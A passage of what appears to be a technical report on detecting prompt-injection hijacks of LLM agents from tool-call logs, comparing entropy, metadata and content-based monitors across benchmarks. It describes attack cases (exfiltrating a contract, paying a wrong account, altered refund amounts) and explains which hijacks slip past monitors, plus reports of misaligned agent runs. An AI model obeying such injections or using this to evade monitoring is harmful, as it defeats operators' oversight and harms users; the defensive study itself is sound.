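| Many more calls to a usual tool | The agent sends 60 extra emails | 80, 60, 100, 20 | 47 |
| One extra call | The agent forwards the contract to an outsider | 80, 60, 41, 20 | 0.02 |
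| Only an argument | An email that the manager asked for goes to a different address | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 0 |

As before, by chance alone *G* averages about 3 and exceeds 16.3 in one window in 1,000. If the other counts stay the same, the attacker has to send 33 extra emails to pass that threshold, so forwarding the single contract leaves *G* far below it.

A hijack can also replace one call with another. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to check a refund and transfer the same amount to a savings account, but an injected command makes the agent call pay_bill instead of transfer_money. If the four-tool agent replaced one calendar call with a send call, *G* would be 0.08.

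Relative entropy can miss a call to a new tool. Suppose the baseline has 200 calls, and we smooth it by adding one imaginary call to "any other tool". The baseline counts are then 80, 60, 40, 20 and 1, the same as in the window with the deletion, so the relative entropy is zero. With a baseline of 10,000 calls, smoothed the same way, *G* is about 5.9, still well below the threshold of 18.5 for five categories. This baseline predicts a call to an unknown tool about once in 50 windows, so one such call is only mildly surprising. A rule against unfamiliar tools would catch the deletion immediately.

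The last row of the table is the hardest case. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls it within-tool hijacking. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, and a message from elsewhere induces the agent to pay a different account. The tool and the amount are the same as in the legitimate payment. The attacker may not need to change the recipient. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a user wants to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false "Correction" entry in the transaction data changes the total, so the agent sends the right person the wrong amount.

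### Why a better statistic would not help

The zero in the last row is not a weakness of the *G* statistic. It follows from a general result called the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be the complete record of a session, with distribution *P_X* for benign sessions and *Q_X* for hijacked ones. Let *Y* be whatever the monitor calculates from that record, such as the list of tool names. Then

*D*(*Q_Y*‖*P_Y*) ≤ *D*(*Q_X*‖*P_X*).

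The reason is that the relative entropy of the complete record has two parts:

*D*(*Q_X*‖*P_X*) = *D*(*Q_Y*‖*P_Y*) + *D*(*Q_X|Y*‖*P_X|Y*).

The first part is the difference between benign and hijacked sessions in *Y*. The second is the average difference that remains between benign and hijacked sessions with the same *Y*. Neither part can be negative, so *Y* never contains more evidence than *X*. When a hijack changes only a recipient and *Y* is the list of tool names, the first part is zero and all the evidence is in the second, which a monitor of tool names discards.

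If *Y* has the same distribution in benign and hijacked sessions, so does any score calculated from it. A detector that flags 5% of benign sessions will also flag 5% of hijacked ones, and its AUROC will be 0.5. This holds for Shannon entropy, relative entropy, the conditional entropy of the next tool, and a neural network trained on tool names. Collecting more calls doesn't help, because the total evidence in Stein's lemma is the number of calls times the evidence per call, which is zero here.

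The condition is strict because it covers everything the monitor records. A different recipient may well leave no other trace in the metadata. But a different search term could return a larger result and lead the agent to make different calls afterwards. A monitor that records result sizes and call order might then have some evidence of the hijacking, though perhaps very little.

### What an extra field can and cannot reveal

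The same equation suggests that recording more of the session would help. The earlier baseline for recipients had 30 emails to colleagues, two to each of five suppliers and one imaginary email to any other domain. If a hijack redirects ten of the emails meant for colleagues to a single unfamiliar domain, the tool counts do not change, but the relative entropy of the recipients is 0.57 bits. That gives a *G* of about 32, which is above the threshold of 22.5 for seven groups, although the threshold is only approximate when a value is this rare in the baseline.

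If the hijack redirects only one email in 40, the relative entropy is 0.0002 bits, because one email barely changes the overall distribution. The log still shows the new recipient, so checking it against a list of known recipients can detect a single-step hijack that an entropy calculation would miss.

Even such a list fails if the attacker is someone the agent normally deals with. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a 90-case benchmark built around such attackers, including vendors who share a company's workspace, outside contributors to a software project, and buyers and sellers in a marketplace dispute. In each case, the attacker plants text to corrupt a decision that the user's own task requires.

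In one case, a buyer's evidence falsely claims that the authorised refund is $1,074.99, when the amount in the order record is $899.99. If the attack works, the agent calls the usual refund tool for the right buyer but enters the wrong amount. A monitor could log refund amounts, but neither figure is unusual for a marketplace, so it would have to compare the refund with the order record to detect the error.

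In another case, the buyer of a used camera submits measurements showing that it doesn't meet its specifications, and the seller plants text intended to make the agent dismiss the measurements as subjective. The legitimate call resolves the dispute with the value "approve_refund", and the hijacked call uses "deny_refund". Both calls use the same tool and dispute number, and the user has specified the two email addresses that should receive the outcome. A monitor of resolutions would record one more denial, which is routine for an agent that settles disputes. If the attack worked in many disputes, the share of denials might rise noticeably, but a month of weak claims might also raise it.

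In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm is in text that the agent writes, such as the body of an email or a note on a software change, so the fields for recipients, amounts and file paths would not reveal it. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defence that tracks where an agent's data comes from. It points out that a call to the expected tool could also be legitimate work, so a test of whether an attack succeeded must look for an unauthorised destination, content or operation.

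### How often the usual tools are enough

Benchmarks give only a rough idea of how many hijacks would leave the tool names unchanged, because their designers choose the attacks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined 97 user tasks with various attacker goals to make 629 test cases. In one defence, a language model selected the tools the user's task required before the agent read any untrusted text. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many of the tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something.

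In 17% of the test cases, or about 107, the tools required for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. This figure probably understates the problem for an entropy monitor, whose baseline may cover all of an agent's work rather than a single task. Debenedetti and colleagues chose the benchmark's tools based on what the user tasks required, so an agent that performed all those tasks would have almost every tool in its baseline. However, an attack that uses the same tools can still change the number of calls. Most attacker goals in AgentDojo are separate tasks, such as sending someone a security code, and these usually add at least one call.

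Some defences address this overlap specifically. For example, when the user's task and the injected task both use a payment tool, *IPIGuard* (2025) adds a fake record that the injected payment has already happened, so the agent can fill in the correct details for the user's payment.

Almost all the cases in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues are overlapping ones, so it cannot show how common such cases are, but it does show that tool names help little with them. The researchers tested two defences that compare an agent's proposed calls with a plan or policy for the task. In a sample of runs with two models, the agents proposed 173 calls that would have carried out the attack, and the defences blocked 11. All 11 blocks came from checks on the arguments. Checks on the choice of tool blocked none, even though these defences had access to the user's request, which an entropy monitor normally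 would not have.

Current models also seem worse at resisting small changes to a task than at resisting unrelated commands. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven models with injected instructions to perform a slightly wrong version of the agent's next step. For example, an agent that should schedule a recurring payment for 1 April is told to schedule it for 2 April. For comparison, the paper also tested AgentDojo's original attacker goals, such as changing the user's password. The table gives the share of injection positions at which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

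| Model | Unrelated goal | Slightly wrong next step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. A slightly wrong step counted as a success if the agent made the specified call, but an unrelated goal counted only if the agent made a particular change in the simulated accounts. Some of the wrong steps were final answers rather than tool calls.

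A slightly wrong step may also give the attacker nothing useful. Gong and colleagues did not test whether staying close to the task helps an attacker who already has a fixed goal. For instance, an attacker who wants the manager's contract can't get it by altering an argument if the manager's task involves no outgoing message. The attacker has to induce an extra call, which at least appears in the tool counts.

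### Three patterns of hijack in AgentDrift

AgentDrift, the synthetic collection by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, provides more examples. Of its 12,536 sessions, 5,536 contain a successful attack, in one of three patterns:

- In a full hijack (3,136 sessions), every step after the injection serves the attacker.
- In a partial hijack (1,500 sessions), the agent obeys the attacker for one or two steps, then notices the mistake and returns to the user's task.
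- In a delayed execution (900 sessions), the agent continues with the user's task, inserts one hijacked step and then resumes.

The other sessions are 4,000 ordinary ones, 1,500 in which the agent refuses an injection, and 1,500 "hard negatives". The hard negatives are harmless but contain suspicious-looking text, such as a genuine request to forward a report to the company's auditors.

The attacks typically enter through a tool that reads something and cause harm through a tool that changes or sends something. In one session, a bank customer asks about loan fees. The fee lookup returns a false policy about sending sensitive information to an outside address, and the agent registers that address as a payment beneficiary. Across the corpus, injections arrive most often through read_webpage and read_email, while hijacked steps most often call execute_command, forward_email and fill_form.

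This pattern does change the distribution of tool names. Forwarding an email accounts for 7.8% of hijacked steps but only 0.7% of all other steps. Money transfers differ less, at 2.7% of hijacked steps and 1.7% of the others. However, the difference for forwarding is large partly because the language model that wrote the sessions tended to choose email. The banking sessions have no tool for outgoing messages, yet the model tried to forward or send email so often that the researchers' software stopped generating full hijacks for banking after accepting 256 of a planned 720.

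Pinjari and Saint-Germain also counted three surface cues: a recipient outside the user's known contacts and their domains, a web address outside those domains, and at least one of 26 suspicious words or phrases, such as "audit" or "transfer".

| Type of session | Outside recipient | Outside web address | Suspicious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 53.7% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| Benign | 10.0% | 19.8% | 23.9% |
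| Failed attack | 7.9% | 19.2% | 94.7% |
| Hard negative | 9.9% | 18.3% | 97.3% |

An outside recipient is the most useful cue, but it appears in only 53.7% of attacked sessions. That figure is not a reliable estimate for real attacks, because the model often chose to send data to an outside address even when the researchers had asked for another kind of attack. Suspicious wording is more common in failed attacks and hard negatives than in successful attacks. In 20.4% of attacked sessions, none of the three cues appears.

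The researchers then trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, on six features of each session:

1. the number of steps
2. the total number of outside recipients
3. whether any step had an outside recipient
4. whether any step had an outside web address
5. the number of calls to tools with words such as "send", "delete" or "execute" in their names
6. the number of different suspicious words or phrases in the agent's reasoning and the tools' results

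This detector shows what simple counts can achieve when they include some content, but it is not an entropy detector. It was trained on labelled attacks, whereas an entropy monitor is trained only on normal behaviour. Four of the detector's six features also require the text of arguments, results or reasoning.

| Type of session | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 410 of 466 | 88.0% |
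| Partial hijack | 19 of 231 | 8.2% |
| Delayed execution | 31 of 134 | 23.1% |
| Benign | 63 of 600 | 10.5% |
| Failed attack | 42 of 225 | 18.7% |
| Hard negative | 26 of 225 | 11.6% |

The classifier flagged partial hijacks less often than benign sessions. This may be because the partial hijacks in this corpus seldom involve an outside recipient, and a single outside recipient is enough to trigger two of the classifier's features. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest instead that the classifier averages away one or two bad steps among many good ones, but this is less likely because the features are totals and yes-or-no indicators.

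The two features that need only metadata, the number of steps and the number of calls to dangerous-sounding tools, had the smallest weights in the classifier. This is weak evidence against using tool names as a signal, because the list of words used to identify dangerous tools was crude. It includes "email", so reading an email would apparently count as dangerous, but filling in a web form would not.

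### A test with entropy features

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) comes closer to testing an entropy monitor. Part of the study examines whether changes in behaviour can reveal that someone has taken over an agent's session. The detector uses the last 20 calls to calculate how often the agent used each tool, the entropy of each tool's arguments, and statistics on the time between calls. It then measures how far these values are from a baseline, allowing for how much each one normally varies and how they vary together.

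AgentDojo runs have only three to five calls, so Shavit joined 20 to 30 of them into sessions of about 51 calls and simulated 12 users who favoured different kinds of task. The attack affected one or two tasks in each hijacked session. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the behavioural detectors caught only 7% to 12% of hijacked sessions, compared with the 5% that guessing would have caught. A separate check, which compared each call with a plan derived from the user's request, caught 76%.

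The poor result for behavioural detection agrees with the arithmetic for a single extra send. One or two hijacked tasks add only a few unusual calls to a session of 51, and those calls may well use tools that the simulated user often needs. The test doesn't show how entropy would do by itself, because the detector combined it with other features. The timing was also artificial, and the hijacks came from logs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In a small live trial with a current agent, none of the attacks succeeded.

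### Arguments that change without an attack

Recording more arguments also exposes the monitor to harmless or accidental changes in them. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that when agents remember facts about their users from earlier conversations, irrelevant personal preferences can alter the arguments of a professional tool call. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user likes to skim novels. It then chooses "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

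The researchers wrote 105 scenarios and compared agents with such memories to agents with neutral ones. They measured the share of important arguments that changed for the worse relative to an agent with no memories. Across eight models, this share was 38% to 83% with the biased memories and 5% to 12% with the neutral ones. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. When they gave two of the models memories written for other scenarios, the effect fell to 85% of its original size in one model and 41% in the other.

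Some real tools have arguments that could change in the same way. An automated scan of 6,062 MCP tools flagged 608, or 10%, as susceptible. When the researchers tried to produce the effect, they succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and three of 50 others. In one test, a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a private code repository public.

An attacker might want the same change, and the logged call would look the same either way. If the memory were new, a monitor that recorded the repository's visibility could raise a useful alarm, but the operator would be wrong to conclude that someone had hijacked the agent. If the memory had been there while the monitor learned its baseline, public repositories might already look normal, and the monitor could miss a real attack.

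## Are tool names and counts enough in tests, or must the monitor read content?

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained the same detector twice on the same sessions from the RAS-Eval benchmark, first with only metadata and then with only content. The detector's AUROC was 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. The gap is large, but the attacks in RAS-Eval differ from ordinary prompt injection, and other tests show that detectors can score well on content for the wrong reasons.

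### The same network with different features

RAS-Eval has 34 tools and 80 tasks, which involve calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. The data contain 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones.

For the metadata version, Zavrak recorded each call's tool name, the length of its result and a hash of its arguments. A hash is a number, here from 0 to 9,999, that a fixed formula produces from a text. Identical arguments always get the same number, but similar arguments get unrelated ones, so a detector can recognise an argument from its training data without any information about its meaning. The hash therefore gave this version slightly more information than a log of names and sizes would.

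The content version used an existing language model to convert each call's arguments into 384 numbers and its result into another 384. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The conversion used only the first 512 characters of each text, so an instruction planted further down a long web page would not have affected the numbers.

The detector was a neural network that treated a session as a graph, with links between consecutive calls and between calls that appear to share data. The links made little difference. A network without them scored 0.896 with content, and XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, scored 0.975.

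If a detector's scores for benign and attacked sessions followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.640 would catch about 13% of attacked sessions at a 5% false-positive rate. At the same false-positive rate, it would catch about 62% with an AUROC of 0.917 and about 87% with an AUROC of 0.975.

The metadata score is also uncertain. Zavrak repeated the test with three random divisions of the tasks, and the score's standard deviation was 0.106. Another version of the detector trained on benign sessions alone before it received any labelled attacks. With metadata, it scored 0.510, which is practically the same as guessing.

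Reading content did not work equally well against every attack. The table shows the content network's results for one of the three divisions.

| What the attack changed | Attacked sessions | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and results | 527 | 86.9% |
| Results only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

The last row is the closest to within-tool hijacking, in which the agent uses the right tool to pay the wrong account. The network detected 21 of the 57 sessions, but with so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 50%. Zavrak suggests that swapping one file path or identifier for another changes the numbers too little to stand out from normal variation. The network also had no record of which file the user wanted, so even reading the path perfectly would not have shown that it was wrong.

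Content was less useful on a second benchmark, ATBench, which has 999 usable sessions and 2,084 different tools. The best detector there had an AUROC of 0.784. It caught 61% of attacked sessions and flagged 21% of benign ones. ATBench sessions typically have only two or three calls, and Zavrak describes the attacks as semantically subtle.

### Recognising the task instead of the attack

Zavrak's metadata score was an AUROC of 0.640 when the test used only tasks that were absent from the training data. When the sessions were divided at random, the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, and the AUROC was 0.898, which on its own would suggest that tool names and sizes are nearly sufficient.

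The difference arises because a detector can learn which task a session belongs to. Suppose a dataset has two tasks with 100 sessions each. In the calendar task, 95 sessions contain an attack, and in the web-search task, 50 do. A detector with no information about attacks could give a high score to any session that uses calendar tools and a low score to the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.78 on this dataset but 0.5 on a new task with different tools.

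The argument hash probably made this worse. If several attacked sessions of one task contain the same substituted file path, the network can memorise the path's hash, which doesn't help on a new task with different paths and unrelated hashes. When the same kind of network used content, its score fell less on new tasks, from 0.992 to 0.891.

Tool names do not always cause this problem. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on AgentDrift, the synthetic collection, using only the number of calls to each tool. It scored 0.777 on the standard split and 0.788 on tasks it had not seen. All the tasks within one AgentDrift domain, such as banking, share the same tools, so the tool names provide little information about the task.

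An entropy monitor is less prone to this error because it is trained only on activity presumed to be normal, so it cannot learn to associate calendar tasks with attacks. But it can still wrongly flag a new task, which, like an attack, may involve an unusual mix of tools.

### What the metadata score implies for entropy

An entropy monitor calculates its statistics from the same kinds of fields that Zavrak's metadata network used. By the data-processing inequality, those statistics cannot contain more evidence than the fields themselves, so no entropy monitor can outperform the best possible detector that uses those fields.

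However, an entropy monitor could still score higher than the trained network's 0.640. The network learned from fewer than 605 benign sessions, because Zavrak kept some for testing, and it evidently learned patterns that applied only to particular tasks. A cruder summary can sometimes carry over better to new conditions. In the network traffic discussed earlier, entropy features alone detected more of the port-scan attacks on a new day than conventional features did, despite a lower AUROC. An entropy monitor could also compare an agent with its own history or combine many sessions, whereas the trained network judged each session separately.

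The network also had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled attacks, which an entropy monitor would not have. A monitor without examples of attacks would be unlikely to do much better on the same single sessions, though this is an inference because Zavrak did not test entropy.

The choice of attacks matters more. In a prompt injection, the attacker has to persuade the agent to do something, which often adds a call or changes which tool the agent uses. Many of the RAS-Eval attacks instead change a call's arguments or result directly. For example, a compromised server might return "false" for a safety check when the correct answer is "true". The agent may then make the same calls it would have made anyway, so a detector that uses only tool names has little to find. Metadata might work better against hijacks that need an extra email or payment.

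Testing on these attacks may also make reading content seem more useful than it would be against injection. A detector can flag a falsified result in the text without determining whether the agent acted on it.

All the attacked sessions came from GLM-4-Flash, while the benign sessions came from eight models, so a detector might recognise the model instead of the attack. Zavrak tested this for metadata by training a classifier to pick out GLM-4-Flash's benign sessions. Its AUROC was 0.41, so the metadata did not identify the model. There were too few benign GLM-4-Flash sessions to compare content within that model, so its writing style may account for some of the content detectors' success.

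### Shortcuts in content and metadata

Abbasi and colleagues show that a high score from reading content can be misleading. On AgentDrift, a classifier based on the words in a session had an AUROC of 0.999. One of its most useful clues was the number "2026", which appeared in 74% of benign training sessions and fewer than 5% of attacked ones. Benign and attacked sessions seem to follow different templates, which the classifier had learned to recognise.

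AgentDojo, whose sessions are recordings of real models, has a different shortcut. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of its successful attacks and in none of the benign sessions the researchers used, so searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also appear in 94.7% of unsuccessful attacks, so the search is useful for detecting a planted instruction but not for determining whether the agent obeyed it.

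To see whether anything the detectors learned applied elsewhere, the researchers trained them on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. For comparison, they trained the same types of detector on some of AgentDojo's user tasks and tested them on others.

| Features | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
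| Ten measures of behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| The same measures plus tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Words in the session | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Detectors that read content did best within each benchmark, but every detector in the middle column did about as well as guessing. The benchmarks differ in many ways, including their tools, attacks and definitions of a successful attack, so the test cannot show which difference caused the poor results. Still, a company should not expect a detector trained on public data to work on its own agents, whichever features it uses.

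The ten measures of behaviour in the first row are the closest to what an entropy monitor would use. They include the number of calls, the number of different tools as a share of all calls, immediate repetitions, the share of calls to tools with names such as "send" or "delete", the number of arguments, and the length of results. The average length of results had the largest weight. Attacked sessions in AgentDrift had unusually short results, even at steps that had nothing to do with the attack, which suggests that the short results come from a quirk of the software that generated the sessions.

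Removing the two measures of result length lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.11 to 0.22 on domains absent from its training data, which would put it at about 0.78 or lower in all five domains. In AgentDojo, attacked sessions had slightly longer results than benign ones, so a rule learned on AgentDrift would wrongly associate longer results with benign sessions.

Result length is also a poor basis for an alarm because an attacker may write part of the result. When Abbasi and colleagues lengthened the injected results in AgentDrift, the detector in the second row caught 3% of attacks, down from 77%. They did not test whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

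Tool counts helped only while the detector knew most of the tools. In AgentDrift, adding them raised the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.879. The advantage disappeared when the researchers hid the names of about half the tools, and with every name hidden the AUROC was 0.787, lower than without tool counts. An entropy monitor, unlike this detector, does not need to learn what each tool means, but many new names would still disrupt its baseline.

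### Tests that use the shape of a run

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, reports a more favourable result in its summary of a 2026 conference talk. The speakers studied 656 runs of Claude models, using clean runs as a baseline and looking at the number, order and variety of the agent's tool calls. On well-defined tasks, these measures alone identified misbehaviour with 100% precision. On vague tasks, the signal became unreliable, and 30% of the misaligned runs looked normal until someone compared their outputs.

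Variety of tool calls is close to what entropy measures, so this result is encouraging for entropy monitors. But 100% precision means only that every alarm was correct. A monitor that flagged five of 50 misbehaving runs and no others would have 100% precision while missing 90% of the misbehaviour. The precision estimate would also be uncertain if there were few alarms. Twenty correct alarms out of twenty would be consistent with a true precision as low as 86%. The summary gives neither the number of alarms nor the share of misbehaving runs the monitor caught, and no fuller report of the experiment appears to be public.

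The misbehaviour may also have been unlike a hijack. Datadog reports that only adversarial prompts framed around rewards reliably broke the models' alignment, and its summary does not mention instructions planted in emails or web pages. The summary's distinction between well-defined and vague tasks is still plausible. A fifth step stands out when an agent always takes the same four, but an agent asked to "look into" something has no usual number of steps.

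Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, studied faults that produce no clear error message. They recorded runs of two multi-agent systems, one that answers stock market questions and one that helps with research and writing. They described each run with 16 features, such as the number of steps, the number of distinct steps, the time taken and the amount of text processed.

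XGBoost classified 98% of the stock-market runs and 95% of the writing runs correctly. A second method is more like an entropy monitor because it learned only from normal runs and drew a boundary around them. It classified 96% and 90% correctly, respectively. Its published precision and recall in the stock-market test imply that it found 422 of 438 anomalies and raised nine false alarms in about 270 normal runs.

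These results are much better than Zavrak's metadata score, but the definition of an anomaly made the task easier. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run as anomalous if any agent or tool appeared in it more than once, if the run left the path that an expert had specified, or if an error occurred. A detector can determine the first condition almost directly from the number of steps and the number of distinct steps. Path features were indeed the most important for both methods. An email agent calls the same tools many times a day, so the repetition rule would be useless for it.

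XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 stock-market anomalies, and the second method missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs had short paths without repetitions or errors, and resembled normal ones. A hijack consisting of one ordinary call would probably look similar.

Omissions are even harder to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that an omission barely changes the structure of a run, because the remaining text and tool use look ordinary. The deadline attack described earlier, in which an agent leaves an urgent message out of its summary, is an example. Reading the text does not guarantee detection either. The paper cites a study that tested five language-model judges and five prompting strategies on runs that only appeared to succeed, and no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

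In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to classify written logs of agents' actions. The model read tool names and, where the log included them, details such as the recipient of an email. It flagged 10 of 15 benign logs as malicious, or 66.7%. Zavrak quotes this percentage without the sample size. With so few logs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 85%.

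The other results show that the model could not tell the two kinds of log apart. It labelled nine of the 15 malicious logs as malicious, a lower share than for the benign logs, and labelled all the rest, of both kinds, "suspicious". When one agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed a report, the model classified this as data theft. It classified another agent, which read a password file and contacted an attacker's server, as only suspicious.

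Del Rosario attributes the false alarms to the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. Telling the model that most business activity is harmless, and giving it an example of each kind, changed none of the totals. This experiment is weak evidence about logs in general, but it shows that reading content is not enough if a detector was trained on too little normal activity.

### Direct tests of entropy monitors

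No published study appears to have tested whether the entropy or relative entropy of tool calls alone can detect agents hijacked through prompt injection. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' logs, from searches up to September 2026. The detectors included rules, decision trees, neural networks and language-model judges, but judging by the review's descriptions, none was an entropy monitor. The review was not systematic, so it may have missed some evaluations.

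Most search results for "entropy" and "prompt injection" describe detectors that measure a model's uncertainty about its next word, which a tool log does not record. *DualSentinel* (2026) looks for an unusual drop in this uncertainty while the model writes an answer, which can happen when an attack forces it to produce a fixed text. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) looks for lasting changes in that uncertainty as the model reads a user's message.

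Other researchers have applied entropy or divergence to tool use, but for different purposes. *ToolTweak* (2025) studies attacks that make an agent prefer a particular tool, and measures their success by how close the agent has come to choosing that tool every time, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, calculates the entropy of attack patterns across eight models and finds that a fixed set of rules catches fewer attacks when the patterns are more varied. Fernandez did use divergence to raise alarms, but on agents whose behaviour had drifted, none of which had obeyed a planted instruction. One was built with the LangGraph framework, and its tool choices followed fixed logic.

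The closest test is still Shavit's, which combined the entropy of tool arguments with tool frequencies and the timing of calls. It detected hijacking poorly, as described earlier, but Shavit also tried the same detectors on two other changes. In one, a different user took over partway through a session. In the other, the mix of tasks gradually shifted towards another user's. The table gives the share of affected calls that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5%. The detectors in the table used no information from the separate plan check.

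| Change in the session | Baseline from the user's earlier sessions | Baseline from the current session |
|---|---|---|
| A different user takes over | 24.2% | 11.9% |
| The mix of tasks gradually shifts | 12.8% | 14.9% |
| An injection hijacks one or two tasks | 7.2% | 11.4% |

With a baseline from earlier sessions, the detector's results on hijacking were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. It did better when a different user took over, which changes much more of the session, but it still missed about three quarters of the affected calls.

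When Shavit shortened the sessions from about 51 calls to about 20, the detector that takes its baseline from the current session did little better than chance, even on the takeover and the gradual shift (AUROC 0.54 to 0.57). It needed 20 calls before it could score, so it was active for only 10% of the calls. Half of the coding sessions in the TraceLab data had 25 calls or fewer.

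## What do order, task and context add?

In Shavit's study, checking each call against the user's request caught far more hijacked sessions than statistics on the agent's habits did. An entropy monitor relies on such statistics, because it measures how common each kind of call is. Other detectors test whether a call fits the calls before it, the user's task or the people the user deals with. Most need more information than a log of tool names contains, and some need access to the model itself.

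### Sequences of system calls

The idea of checking order comes from work on protecting individual computers. To open a file or send data, a program makes a request to the operating system, known as a system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded which system calls follow one another while a program runs normally, then treated new combinations as possible signs of an intrusion.

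Their worked example starts with this normal run of eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

For each call in a normal run, the method records which calls come one, two and three places later. For instance, either "read" or "getrlimit" comes directly after "open". An eight-call run contains 18 pairs of calls at most three places apart. If a later run has "open" as its fourth call instead of "mmap", four of its pairs never occurred in the normal run, such as "open" directly after "open", so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

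The entropy of the calls is 2.16 bits in both runs, because the normal run has three mmaps and two opens, the new run has two mmaps and three opens, and the other calls occur once in each. Even the conditional entropy of the next call given the current one stays at 0.96 bits. Both measures depend on how varied the calls are, whereas the database records which call followed which.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 messages that covered as many normal variations as possible, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, about 1,500 database entries described all of this activity. When they compared other programs with sendmail's database, roughly 5% to 32% of the sequences were abnormal. The method also detected several common attacks on sendmail and on a printing program. Hofmeyr, Forrest and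 Somayaji later gave evidence that short sequences distinguish normal from abnormal operation in several common Unix programs. Critics objected that the approach raised too many false alarms and that an intruder could imitate normal sequences.

The approach suits sendmail because the program's code allows only certain sequences. An agent can do the same task in different ways, so its database would take longer to fill and would rule out fewer sequences. The database also ignores each call's arguments, so if the office manager has ever asked her agent to find and forward a document, the contract hijack follows an order already in the database. Forrest and colleagues expected difficulty detecting an intruder who logs in with someone else's password, and a hijacked agent is similar because it already has legitimate access.

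### Learning a workflow from logs

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, combined order with content. Their detector needs the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, which a recorder between the agent and its tools can collect. One of their test agents directs patients to the right clinic department, and the detector learns its normal behaviour in three steps:

1. It arranges the tools in levels. The agent always looks up symptoms before it consults a department, so the symptom tools go on higher levels. Orthopaedics and psychiatry can come in either order, so they share a level.
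2. It splits each session into units that follow one path down the levels. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort produces one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
3. A language model summarises units that use the same tools as a rule, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

TraceAegis flags a new session that contains an unfamiliar unit. If all the units are familiar, it checks whether the conditions in the rules hold.

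Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal sessions for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchase requests at a car maker. Half the abnormal sessions used an unfamiliar sequence. The others used a familiar sequence in the wrong circumstances, for example by sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis had an F1 score of 0.965 on the clinic test and 0.932 on the purchasing test. DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 0.850 and 0.842. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that each test included 300 benign sessions, of which TraceAegis flagged about 10 in the clinic and 21 in purchasing, giving false-positive rates of about 3% and 7%.

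In the clinic, TraceAegis detected 148 of the 150 abnormal sessions with familiar tool sequences. A record of tool order alone would not reveal these sessions. The result is encouraging, but the clinic is a favourable case because the patient's symptoms pass through the first tools, so the log shows what the patient needed. By contrast, the office manager's request never reaches the mail server, and her agent does a wider range of work.

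The researchers also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences they had created. In one attack, a planted instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. If each of the agent's five stages is one call, the tool entropy is 2.32 bits in either order. The researchers do not give a false-positive rate for this test, so it shows only that TraceAegis can find such attacks.

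### Comparing the steps with the task

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) compares the agent's steps directly with the user's request. Its detector converts the request and each step into numbers that represent their meaning. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, compresses the steps into 128 numbers, and the detector measures how far these are from 128 numbers that represent the task. A second network reconstructs the steps from the compressed version. The reconstruction should be less accurate for an unusual sequence because both networks were trained only on valid ones.

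On a validation set, comparing the steps with the task gave an F1 score of 0.82, reconstructing the steps gave 0.75, and combining the two methods gave 0.92. Task and order therefore seem to provide partly different evidence.

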